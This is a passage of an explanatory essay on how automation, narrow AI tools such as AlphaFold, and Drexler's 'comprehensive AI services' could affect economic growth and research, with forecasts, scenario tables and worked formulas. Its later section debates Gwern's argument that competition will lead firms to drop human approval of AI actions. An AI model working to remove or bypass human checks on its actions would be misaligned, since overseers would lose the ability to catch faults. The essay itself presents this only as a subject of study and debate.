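The example also assumes that the elasticity stays the same however far automation goes. *Comment on Barnett 2025* criticises this assumption in Barnett's calculation of how much output would rise if the workforce for remote jobs grew a thousandfold, because economists estimate elasticities from much smaller changes. Barnett calculated a 300-fold rise with an elasticity of 10, but a rise of only 1.5 to 3 times with an elasticity of 0.5. People may find it easy at first to replace other work with remote work, and then run out of ways to do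 so. If the same is true of tasks in general, large-scale automation would bring results closer to the right-hand column of the table.

The list of tasks is also fixed, whereas real economies keep creating new work for people. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that new tasks roughly kept pace with automation in the United States between 1947 and 1987, but replaced only about half of the automated tasks between 1987 and 2017. A machine that can do half of today's tasks may therefore do a smaller share of future ones.

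### What partial automation can achieve

The two yardsticks for the industrial revolution, the rate of growth and the eventual change in living standards, can also be applied to this example. Automating a fixed share of tasks raises the rate of growth only while the automation continues. With σ at 0.5, the economy has to automate about 1 per cent of its remaining tasks every year to keep output growing at 2 per cent a year by automation alone, and about 12 per cent to keep it growing at 30 per cent.

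At that pace, machines would do about two thirds of all tasks after nine years, nine tenths after eighteen and 97 per cent after twenty-seven. Partial automation can therefore bring explosive growth for a while, but automation alone cannot sustain it while much of the work still needs people. Narrow AI could pass the test only briefly, unless many narrow systems together covered nearly all tasks.

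On the second yardstick, the result depends only on how much work machines eventually do. Matching the 33-fold rise in world output per person between pre-industrial times and 2000 would require automating 83 per cent of tasks with σ at 0.5, or 97 per cent with σ at zero. Automating half of tasks would raise output at most fourfold, about as much as seventy years of growth at 2 per cent. That would be a remarkable achievement for narrow machines, but far short of another industrial revolution. However, other sources of growth would add to this gain, and the second yardstick has no deadline.

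### A formula for the next ten years

For small changes, economists can largely ignore the elasticity of substitution. A theorem by the economist Charles Hulten gives a simple approximation:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of costs affected × average saving

If AI makes work that accounts for 5 per cent of the economy's costs 10 per cent cheaper, productivity rises by about 0.5 per cent, the product of the two figures. The elasticity of substitution, σ, hardly matters here because small savings give people little reason to change what they buy. For a 10 per cent saving on half of all tasks, this formula gives a 5 per cent fall in total costs, while the exact figure with σ at 0.5 is 5.07 per cent. For a 90 per cent saving, the formula gives 45 per cent and the exact figure is 57 per cent. The formula is therefore much better suited to forecasts for the next few years than to questions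 about an industrial revolution.

In 2024, Acemoglu used a simple formula to predict how much AI would add to American productivity over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got a figure ten times as large from the same formula. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
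| Share of those tasks that would be profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Gain in total factor productivity over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Each forecast is the product of the four numbers above it. Multiplying the first two gives the share of the economy that AI changes, 4.6 per cent for Acemoglu and 30 per cent for Aghion and Bunel. Multiplying the saving on labour by labour's share of costs gives the saving on total costs.

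The tenfold gap comes from several inputs. In proportional terms, the share of tasks that AI could affect accounts for nearly half of it, and the share that would be profitable to automate accounts for about a third. If Acemoglu had raised only the first share, to 60 per cent, his forecast would have been 2 per cent.

According to MIT Sloan, Acemoglu expected GDP to rise by about 1.1 per cent over the decade, and by 1.8 per cent at most. GDP can rise by more than total factor productivity because firms also invest in more equipment. Acemoglu (2024) defends looking only ten years ahead by arguing that most near-term effects must come from existing technologies and improvements to them. He adds that nobody can confidently predict what AI will do in twenty or thirty years.

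Acemoglu's inputs now look too cautious. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026, tasks on which people made significant use of AI accounted for about 14 per cent of paid work. They assume that AI was helping with or doing a tenth of that work, and their middle scenario sets the gain from each use at 0.35 on a logarithmic scale. In the formula, these numbers give a productivity gain of about 0.3 per cent, already nearly half of what he expected in ten years. This is only a rough check, because the definitions differ somewhat and the one-tenth share is a judgement based on surveys of firms.

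Even Aghion and Bunel forecast that AI will add only 0.7 percentage points a year to growth. Crafts estimates that computing added about the same to American growth in 1974–90, although his figure includes the contribution of extra computers as well as productivity. In both forecasts, AI looks like an ordinary general-purpose technology in its first decade.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues built their model to cover much larger effects as well. In the model, AI can directly affect only cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs and employ 62 per cent of American workers. The other workers range from builders to care assistants.

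Each scenario sets how much work AI could affect by 2030, how often people use it for that work, and how much more productive it makes the work. When people use AI, it either helps a worker or automates the work. Automated work needs computers and other capital, which cost more to supply as demand grows. Replaced workers have to look for other jobs, and some stay unemployed while they look. The results below are for the start of 2030, and the effects on GDP are relative to an economy that grows by 2 per cent a year without AI.

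| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all paid work that AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all paid work done by or with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of cognitive work fully automated | 3% | 14% | 43% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Effect on the level of GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
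| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Growth of total factor productivity | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario gives results only slightly larger than Acemoglu's forecast, and the substantial one resembles forecasts that banks and consultancies published in 2023. Only the extreme scenario comes near the thresholds for transformative AI. In that scenario, total factor productivity grows about seven times as fast as it would without AI, which passes the lower threshold of three to five times the usual rate, but GDP growth is only half the 30 per cent that the stricter threshold requires.

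Most of the extra output in the extreme scenario comes from capital. Total factor productivity is 13 per cent higher than without AI, but GDP is 32 per cent higher, because the economy has 56 per cent more capital to do the automated work. If capital were harder to supply, with a supply elasticity of 1 instead of the 3 that Korinek and colleagues assume, GDP would be only 21 per cent higher. If investors would supply any amount of capital at today's rate of return, GDP would be 43 per cent higher. The worked example leaves out this constraint because it assumes that machines are free and unlimited.

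Baumol's effect shows up in wages. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers earn 11.5 per cent less than they would without AI, while other workers earn 34 per cent more because their work has become the bottleneck. Total income from labour hardly changes, and almost all the gain in GDP goes to the owners of capital. Unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 18 per cent, so the movement of workers assumed in the worked example is slow and painful here.

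Growth of 15 per cent could not last long in such an economy. If machines did all cognitive work free and without limit, and all other work stayed as it was, the formula from the worked example would put output at about seven times its starting level. An economy growing at the extreme scenario's rate would reach that level in about thirteen years. To grow much further, it would need machines for physical work, or better technology in general. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because their model leaves out robotics.

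The model gives the same results whether one general agent or thousands of narrow systems do the automated work. In the extreme scenario, machines fully take over 27 per cent of all paid work, and people still do most tasks. In principle, narrow AI could therefore produce double-digit growth, at least for some years.

In the extreme scenario, use of AI in the work it could affect has to rise from 10 per cent in mid-2026 to 60 per cent in early 2030. Electric motors took about twenty years to make a similar advance in American factories, partly because people had to redesign the work around them. If narrow AI needs the same kind of adaptation, that timetable looks out of reach, even if the systems are good enough.

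Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios and do not present them as forecasts. The Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI, published the paper, and its measure of current AI use comes from conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. But economists can measure most of the inputs over the next few years, and anyone who doubts an input can change it and see how the results change.

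### The dispute over double-digit growth

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that AI could push growth to 10–15 per cent a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call rates above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. They consider 4–5 per cent, more than twice the recent rate, a more reasonable baseline. They think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening but will take time to show up in GDP.

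They recommend first asking how much richer people will be in fifteen years, then working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in fifteen years grows by 4.7 per cent a year. One that grows by 16.6 per cent a year becomes ten times as large in fifteen years and a hundred times as large in thirty. In the worked example, with σ at 0.5 and no other source of growth, doubling output requires automating 29 per cent of tasks, and increasing it tenfold requires automating 68 per cent. On these assumptions, a forecast of double-digit growth for fifteen years implies that machines will take over most of the economy's work by about 2041.

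Moll and Imas say that double-digit growth requires all five of the assumptions they list. Comparing these with the extreme scenario shows where the disagreement lies.

| Assumption | Treatment in the extreme scenario |
|---|---|
| Automation is fast and covers the whole economy | Fast, but limited to cognitive work |
| People keep spending heavily on what machines produce | Partly: with σ at 0.5, spending shifts towards human work |
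| Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it | Holds by assumption: job losses cannot cause a slump in demand |
| AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value | Holds by assumption: the model leaves out catastrophes |
| AI automates research and technology improves explosively | Hardly needed: the stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent larger |

The comparison suggests that very fast growth does not require all five conditions. The extreme scenario reaches 15 per cent growth with only part of the economy automated, some shift in spending and almost no boost from new ideas. However, it assumes very rapid progress in AI, some of which might come from AI doing AI research. It also covers only a few years, and double-digit growth lasting decades would require more of the five conditions to hold.

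On the other hand, the extreme scenario assumes some of what Moll and Imas doubt most. If a fifth of cognitive jobs disappear in less than four years, many households will spend less, and firms may put off investing. The model leaves out these effects, so its figure of 15 per cent is probably too high for the amount of automation it assumes. Moll and Imas also mention messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", which people value partly because another person provides them. If these are hard to replace, the true elasticity may be lower than 0.5.

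They have backed their view by betting that real GDP per person in the United States will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. They would lose the bet if the extreme scenario came true.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines whether broad automation could make growth about ten times as fast, and weighs nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks and the pace of automation. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* finds that bottlenecks hold back growth less than its researchers had expected. In Epoch's GATE model, growth above 30 per cent requires machines to do roughly 50–70 per cent of tasks, but growth accelerates sharply well before that. The model's standard setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, and growth usually still accelerated sharply when bottlenecks were much tighter.

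Jones and Tonetti project slower growth. If automation continues as it has in American business as a whole, growth is only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the entire economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last bottleneck tasks. Both projections already allow for automation speeding up research.

These models disagree more about how quickly machines will take over new tasks than about bottlenecks. In the worked example, automating half of all tasks raises output fourfold, however long it takes. If it takes five years, the economy grows by 32 per cent a year, enough to meet the strictest threshold for transformative AI. If it takes thirty, growth is 4.7 per cent a year, which is within the range that Moll and Imas expect.

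## Machines that speed up invention

Automating half of an economy's tasks raises output to a new level, but growth then slows to the rate that other sources can sustain. An invention that makes further inventions easier to find may have a more lasting effect. *Generative AI at the crossroads*, by the economists Martin Baily, David Byrne, Aidan Kane and Paul Soto, explains the difference using the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope.

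Light bulbs made workplaces brighter and safer, so productivity grew faster while they were spreading. Once nearly every workplace had them, growth returned to its earlier rate, although output per hour stayed higher. The dynamo's effect lasted longer because engineers kept improving electrical equipment and users kept finding new uses for it, and each improvement or new use raised growth for a time. The microscope lowered the cost of research, and Baily and colleagues expect such tools to bring a sustained increase in growth.

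Suppose an economy normally grows by 2 per cent a year. An invention that raises output by 10 per cent once everyone has it will leave people 10 per cent richer a century later than they would have been without it. If an invention instead raises growth to 2.5 per cent permanently, the gain takes almost twenty years to reach 10 per cent, but it reaches 63 per cent after a century.

### From hybrid corn to the industrial revolution

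A method of invention is a tool or procedure that makes further inventions easier to find. The standard example is hybrid corn breeding, which Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, called "an invention of a new method of innovating". Breeders crossed genetically different plants to get more vigorous offspring, and the hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 per cent more than ordinary corn. But a hybrid that did well in Iowa might fail in Alabama, where the growing season, insects and diseases were different, so breeders had to develop new hybrids for each region.

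Hybrid corn spread unevenly, even after the breeding method was known. Seed companies first entered the markets where they expected the largest profits, and research stations in the South produced few good hybrids until the mid-1940s. Farmers in parts of Iowa were planting a tenth of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, while farmers in parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that share only after 1948. *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution* (Evenson and Kislev, 2005) finds that the new crop varieties of the Green Revolution in developing countries had much in common with hybrid corn.

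A method of invention can be an organization as well as a machine. Baily and colleagues give as examples the telescope, the DNA sequencer, scientific societies and corporate laboratories.

Crafts argues that the essence of the industrial revolution was a new method of invention. If so, slow productivity growth before 1830 is unsurprising, because a better way of inventing raises productivity over the long run. Crafts suggests that AI might follow this precedent and be the basis of a fourth industrial revolution, because it could make research more productive. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018) similarly think that this effect may be larger than AI's effect on the efficiency of the existing economy.

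The thesis is hard to test because growth accounting doesn't separate the effect of a better method of invention from everything else that raises total factor productivity. The thesis also doesn't specify when the effects would appear. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) agrees that AI is probably a new method of invention but expects its full effects to take time because the economy has to reorganise around it.

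### How economists model the production of ideas

Economists usually describe research with an equation like this one:

new ideas per year = *C* × *S* × *A*^φ

*A* is the stock of ideas, which determines how productive the economy is. *S* is the number of researchers, and *C* measures how much automation multiplies their efforts. The exponent φ shows how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make new ones easier, while a negative φ means each new discovery takes more work because the easy ones have already been made.

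Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth of *A* = *C* × *S* / *A*^(1−φ)

When φ is below 1, the same number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. If φ is 0.5, for example, the economy needs twice as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate after *A* quadruples. Economists describe this as ideas becoming harder to find. Clancy observes in *What if we could automate invention?* that scientific and technological progress seems to be getting harder.

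Until 2003, computer chip manufacturers made the parts on their most advanced chips 30 per cent shorter and narrower every two years, which halved the area each part took up. According to Baily and colleagues, the shrinking then slowed sharply because packing more activity into the same area had begun to produce more heat and raise cooling costs. Engineers kept adding transistors, partly by making the chips larger.

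Without further automation, long-run growth in this model equals the growth in the number of researchers divided by 1−φ. If φ is 0.5 and the number of researchers rises by 1 per cent a year, the stock of ideas grows by 2 per cent a year.

### When a tool automates one step

Aghion and colleagues apply their model of automated tasks to research, which also consists of many tasks, such as finding data, solving equations and running experiments. They again assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so the tasks people still do limit research as a whole. If machines take over a fixed share of research tasks and φ is below 1, technology reaches a higher level than it otherwise would, but its long-run growth rate does not change.

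With an elasticity of 0.5, as in the earlier example of partial automation, a tool that performs 5 per cent of all research tasks perfectly raises *C* by about 11 per cent if researchers move to the remaining tasks. With φ at 0.5, growth first rises from 2 to 2.2 per cent a year, then gradually returns to 2 per cent as ideas become harder to find. The economy ends up about 23 per cent more productive than it would have been without the tool.

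A single research tool therefore seems to raise growth temporarily, rather than permanently as the microscope comparison suggests. Its effect is closer to that of a light bulb, a one-time gain in income, but spread over a much longer period. Because the extra growth fades slowly, the total gain can be large. If tools suddenly took over 29 per cent of research tasks, research output would double and growth would jump to 4 per cent. Fifty years later, growth would still be 2.9 per cent, and people would be almost twice as rich as without the tools. Eventually they would be four times as rich.

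These figures tend to overstate the benefit of narrow tools because they are based on the assumption that freed researchers can speed up the remaining work, which they often cannot. If a tool removes one year from a ten-year project, the project still takes nine years. Extra staff may help to run more clinical trials, but they cannot shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. Judgement can be a bottleneck too, because if a tool proposes a thousand promising molecules, somebody still has to decide which few are worth testing.

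The prospects improve if new tools keep taking over more research tasks. Long-run growth is then

growth of *A* = (growth of *C* + growth of *S*) / (1−φ)

and it can stay high even if the number of researchers never rises, because the same people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. In the example, automating 1 per cent of the remaining research tasks every year makes *C* grow by 2 per cent a year. That eventually triples the economy's growth rate, from 2 to 6 per cent, which would meet the lower of the proposed thresholds for transformative AI. No single tool has to be general for this to happen, but people have to keep finding the next task to automate and building a tool for it. Jones and Tonetti allow for a feedback loop, in which automation produces ideas that make further automation possible, and still project a slow acceleration.

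Full automation of research is very different because machines replace *S* in the equation, and the economy can build more machines as it grows, which it cannot do with researchers. If φ is above zero, growth then accelerates until output in the model becomes infinite in a finite time. A real economy would run into some other limit first. Narrow AI that leaves experiments or judgement to people would not set off this process. Aghion and colleagues raise the possibility that AI could slow growth while some research still needs people. If AI made it easier for rivals to take over an inventor's market, firms would have less reason to pay for human research.

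### A few sciences or all of them

Narrow AI is most likely to transform the economy by speeding up research. Anyone can reuse an idea, and ideas build on one another, so a few research tools could affect industries that never use them directly. Karnofsky's example of AI that speeds up only a few important sciences depends on ideas spreading in this way.

Suppose that one of those sciences is responsible for a tenth of an economy's 2 per cent growth. If AI made that science advance five times as fast, growth would rise to 2.8 per cent. Tripling the growth rate would require the science to advance 21 times as fast, unless its discoveries also sped up other fields. Karnofsky's example therefore depends on choosing a science that many others build on, and on the later steps keeping up.

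### Protein structures as a test case

Biology offers the best evidence so far, because one narrow tool suddenly solved a well-defined problem there. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the chain's sequence cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost 100,000 dollars or more. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, report that researchers had published about 130,000 unique structures since the 1970s, covering less than 0.1 per cent of known proteins.

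Computers were predicting protein structures before AlphaFold. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) describes earlier methods that copied the shapes of similar proteins or assembled a structure from fragments of known ones. In a prediction competition held every two years, the winners' average accuracy score rarely exceeded 40 out of 100 up to 2016. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020, about as accurate as an experiment. The company released 365,000 predicted structures for free in July 2021 and had released more than 200 million a year later.

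Hill and Stein find that laboratories kept solving protein structures by experiment at almost exactly the same rate as before AlphaFold, and did not shift noticeably towards proteins that it predicts badly. Instead, AlphaFold often provided the starting point for an experiment. In X-ray crystallography, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work backwards from the resulting pattern to the shape. This is easier when they can start from the structure of a similar protein, but for unfamiliar proteins there often wasn't one. By early 2024, more than half of the X-ray structures solved this way for proteins without a close relative among known structures began from an AlphaFold prediction.

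Experiments remain useful partly because proteins change shape. AlphaFold 2 usually predicts a protein's default shape, but a biologist may need its shape when attached to a particular drug. The predictions also contain errors, and in one careful comparison about 10 per cent of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. Hill and Stein also raise the possibility that experts keep doing experiments simply because they prefer the work they trained for.

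Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, instead follow the researchers and papers that built on AlphaFold 2 and compare them with other work in structural biology. The table takes its figures for patents, and for structures and papers per researcher, from their study and the rest from Hill and Stein.

| What changed after AlphaFold 2 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Experimental structures solved by the whole field | Almost no change |
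| Experimental structures submitted by researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 | 45–49% more |
| Papers published by those researchers | 2.5% more |
| Basic research on proteins with no earlier structure, relative to those with one | 15–40% more |
| Chance that a patent cites research or researchers building on AlphaFold 2 | 23–34% higher |
| Published early drug tests on proteins with no earlier structure, relative to those with one | No clear change |

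The first two rows look contradictory. A study cited by Hill and Stein found that the most productive biologists were also the most likely to adopt AlphaFold, which may explain the discrepancy. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to correct for this by matching researchers with similar earlier careers, but matching may not remove all the difference between adopters and other researchers. Google DeepMind supported their study, although Innovation Growth Lab states in *Impacts of AI in science* that it kept full control of the analysis.

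The increase in basic research is more convincing, because Hill and Stein compare proteins that gained a structure in 2021 with proteins that already had one. The increase is relative to that second group, so some of it may reflect biologists moving from familiar proteins to neglected ones. That shift could still be valuable. The biochemist Andrea Pauli had spent years studying how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. AlphaFold's structure for a little-known protein led her team to suspect that the protein joined two others to form the part of the sperm that recognises the egg, and further experiments supported the idea.

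Biologists also learned to use the tool quickly. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) finds that AlphaFold's effect on structural biologists' work with computer scientists declined between 2022 and 2024. This was probably because simpler versions and better tutorials had made expert help less necessary. Factories took decades to adapt to electric motors, but a predicted structure fits into a laboratory's existing work much more easily.

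### What still holds up new drugs

Much of the excitement about AlphaFold concerned medicine. Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein and change how it works, so knowing the protein's shape should help with part of the process of developing a drug, but only part.

| Stage | What researchers do | What a predicted structure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Establish that a protein plays a part in a disease, for instance by disabling its gene | Clues about what the protein does |
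| Finding a molecule | Test which molecules attach to the protein, then improve the best ones | A map for screening molecules by computer and adjusting their fit |
| Animal studies | Measure how the body absorbs and breaks down the drug, and whether it is toxic | Little |
| Clinical trials | Find out whether the drug is safe and works in people | Little |

The HIV drug saquinavir shows how much work remains after a protein's structure is known. Researchers had already established that the virus needed a particular protein to reproduce, and in 1989 they published its structure, which allowed them to design molecules to fit it. American regulators approved saquinavir in 1995, after a review accelerated because of the AIDS epidemic. Drug development normally takes 10 to 15 years. Predicting the structure instantly would not have shortened the animal studies and trials that followed.

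AlphaFold has not yet visibly increased even the early testing of molecules on newly modelled proteins. Hill and Stein find no change in the first three years, although their estimates are noisy and leave out much of drug companies' private work. They suggest that biologists first need to learn more about what these proteins do. Drug research was already concentrated on a few proteins, and only 1 per cent of the proteins in their sample were linked to any published test of this kind between 2017 and 2024. Most of the others probably faced obstacles besides the missing structure.

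Google DeepMind (2025) highlights the finding that papers building on AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, but Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found no such increase for the researchers themselves. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* describes the effects on applied innovation as moderate and mixed, and argues that transformative effects probably require AI to be closely integrated with existing research methods, or those methods to change altogether.

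Three years of data are too few to show what AlphaFold will do for medicine, but they fit the model of a tool that automates one step. By July 2022 it had predicted a structure for nearly every known protein, which completed much of its original task. Further gains had to come from using those structures or from automating something else. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes two later tools that widened the range of predictions. ESMFold predicted structures for more than 600 million proteins known only from genetic material collected in the environment, and AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, small molecules and other partners. These tools are also narrow. They resemble the series of new tools that sustained growth requires, but people chose each problem and built each tool.

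### Results from broader systems

Some recent evidence about AI in research concerns language models, which have broader abilities than narrow AI. They can help to write grant applications, review earlier studies and analyse large collections of text, but in these uses a researcher still sets the goal and checks the result. Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI is a method of invention, though they leave open whether it saves writing time once researchers have corrected its drafts.

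Early drafts of their paper also cited a study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, which appeared to show that generative AI greatly sped up the discovery of new materials. They later withdrew the reference because his institution and prominent researchers had questioned whether the work was genuine. The study should not count as evidence for narrow or broader tools.

Research agents attempt every step of a study, from choosing a question to running the experiment and writing the paper. "The AI Scientist" (2024) introduced an early agent of the same name and reported that it could produce publishable papers for as little as 15 dollars each. An independent evaluation in 2025 found that five of the agent's twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors, and that it classified well-known ideas as new. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the evaluation is a poor guide to what they can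 do now.

The major mathematical results of 2026 came from teams of agents, so they do not show what narrow tools can do. They are also weak evidence about how fast agents could develop a drug, because a computer can check a proof but a drug has to go through trials in people.

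## Combining AI services without a general agent

People had to build AlphaFold and each of its successors. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed that AI systems could take over much of this tool-building. A large enough collection of them could then do any task a general agent could, although none of them would pursue broad goals of its own.

Drexler was arguing against a common picture of advanced AI, popularized by Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which a single agent improves itself until it outperforms people at everything. The blogger Scott Alexander explains Drexler's alternative in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) by comparing it with physical machines. The human body can run, lift and fight, but people built the car, the crane and the gun separately, and each does its job better than a body can.

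### Services that build other services

An AI service performs a task for a client, which may be a person or another program. It delivers a bounded result, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's main example is translation, where the job ends once the text is translated. A service that translates chemistry textbooks might need a lot of knowledge about chemistry, but it would use that knowledge only to translate.

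A service's task is therefore limited, but its knowledge can be very broad. Some services would also be agents in a modest sense. In a 2018 talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler counted self-driving cars as agents because they plan and act, but a car's task ends when it reaches its destination.

No fixed set of services could cover every task, because new tasks keep appearing. Drexler therefore includes services that develop new services. When a client needs something new, these development services identify what the client wants, suggest designs, train and test a system, and later monitor and upgrade it. They can also combine existing services.

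AI research is a set of tasks, so the same process can improve AI. Better training methods lead to better development services, which produce still better training methods. The systems improve one another without any of them having to rewrite itself. In 2019 Drexler expected fundamental advances to depend on human insight for some time.

Drexler calls this collection of services comprehensive AI services. In his talk, he said that "comprehensive" has the same role as "general" in "artificial general intelligence". A university can teach almost any subject, although no single lecturer can, and it can hire someone when a new subject appears. Similarly, the collection of services is general because it can add services it lacks.

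The claim that a collection of AI services can match a general agent is partly true by definition. If the collection can develop a service for any task, a general agent cannot offer anything the collection lacks. Drexler accepts that a critic could still doubt whether such a collection is feasible. The definition also doesn't show that developers would prefer to build one.

### Launching a product with separate services

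Suppose a company wants to sell a new bicycle helmet for children. The design stage in this example follows Drexler's outline for engineering services.

| Stage | What happens | Kind of decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Managers ask for a helmet that weighs under 250 grams and costs under 30 pounds | Sets goals | People |
| Specification | A conversation service asks which ages and countries the helmet is for, then writes technical requirements | Sets detailed goals | A service drafts, people approve |
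| Plan | A planning service gives the search, design, testing and logistics services a task, a budget and a deadline each | Divides work | A service |
| Search | A search service collects safety standards and complaints about rival helmets, and another service checks its sources | Checks results | A service |
| Design | A design service generates thousands of shapes, simulates crashes and returns five options that differ in weight, price and protection | Checks results | A service |
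| Choice | Managers pick one of the five | Sets goals | People |
| Testing | A laboratory crashes prototypes while a critic service looks for faults in the design | Checks results | Laboratory staff and a service |
| Fault | A buckle cracks in freezing weather, which the requirements did not mention | Handles a surprise | Development services build a cold-weather test, people decide whether to delay the launch |
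| Launch | A supplier goes bankrupt, and the logistics service finds another at an acceptable price | Handles a surprise | A service, within limits that people set |
| Sales | A monitoring service reports injuries and returns, and managers decide whether to recall the helmet | Checks results | A service reports, people decide |

None of these services has the goal of selling helmets. The design service is finished once it has returned five options. Only the managers pursue a goal through every stage. Drexler regards the managers' involvement as part of the value of the work, because the purpose of design is to give people what they want.

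Unexpected problems are the hardest to leave to AI services. The company could prepare for a supplier's bankruptcy, but a testing service that checked only the written requirements would have approved the buckle. A person or system had to look beyond the assigned job, as the salesman S. B. Paine did when he thought about how the Columbia textile mill would run.

Wei Dai raised a similar doubt in the discussion below *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's summary of Drexler's report of the same name. Dai asked how a service could predict the disruption a new technology might cause. There would be few past cases to learn from, and a narrow system could easily miss something new. A general-purpose reasoner might do better, but it could also replace many of the narrow services.

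### Speed and human attention

The idea of tool AI was a forerunner of Drexler's proposal. According to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, Karnofsky argued in 2012 that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". A tool such as a route planner works out which action would best achieve a goal and shows it to the user, while an agent such as a self-driving car works out the action and carries it out.

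In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen replies that customers usually want the task done for them. People who ask for directions, for example, want to get somewhere, preferably without driving. Agents also save human attention, and they work faster because nobody has to approve each step.

Gwern bases the point about speed on Amdahl's law. If people's part of a job takes a share *h* of the original time, and machines do the rest *s* times faster, then

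speed-up of the whole job = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Suppose a job takes nine hours of work and one hour of human approval. If AI does the work 100 times faster, the job takes 1.09 hours instead of ten, and approval takes up 92 per cent of that time. Dropping approval would make the job another twelve times faster, and a company's gain from removing the person grows as the AI improves.

Human checks can also become less useful. In "advanced chess", players compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, people mainly chose among moves the programs suggested. According to Gwern, from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

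Drexler agrees that speed will favour AI control in tactical tasks such as financial trading and missile defence. He expects people to keep control of strategic decisions, which matter more and allow more time. If an AI system can make an excellent decision, it can also suggest excellent options. In the helmet example, the managers might spend a day choosing a design, but preparing a factory takes months, so an agent that chose for them would save little time.

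That reply is convincing for a few large decisions but less so for thousands of small ones. A manager who needs half an hour per proposal can review sixteen in an eight-hour day. If services produce 1,600 a day, the manager has to ignore most of them or approve them unread. Drexler suggests using AI models of human concerns to pick out the proposals that need attention, but such a model could miss an unusual problem like the buckle.

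Growth can be enormous even if people stay involved, as the earlier example of partial automation showed. Competition is the greater danger to the service model, because a company that keeps human approval may lose customers to one that drops it. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects competitive pressure to adopt them to remain.

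Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. An experiment that concentrates on whatever is hardest to measure can be 50 per cent more efficient than one that divides its effort evenly. An agent can always choose not to act, so with enough data it should do at least as well as a tool. Alexander likewise wondered whether AI could keep solving harder problems without choosing where to direct its attention.

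But all of these choices can be made within a bounded task. A research service could select its own data, run its own searches and still stop once it had delivered an answer. Gwern's argument is a good reason to let AI systems act while they work, but a much weaker reason to give them broad goals that continue after the task ends.

### One broad model or many specialists

Drexler expected AI systems to specialise for the same reason that companies employ specialists. Organic chemistry and customer relations have little in common, so people learn them separately, and he thought machines would too. In his talk, he asked what reward could train one system in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and controlling tennis-playing robots, and concluded that these were separate tasks.

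His report also describes a 2017 translation model that contained thousands of small networks, called experts. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The experts started with the same structure but came to specialise in different aspects of language during training.

Shah drew the opposite lesson from recent progress in computer vision and language processing, where a system trained on a whole task had usually worked better than one that engineers assembled from separate parts. He expected services to come first because they needed less computing power, and more integrated systems to gradually replace them as data and computing power grew. The translation model fits both his view and Drexler's, since its specialists emerged inside a single system that researchers trained as a whole.

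Language models have largely proved Shah right. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text, and because people write about chemistry, Greek and almost everything else, this one task teaches a model about all of them. Drexler had thought no such task existed.

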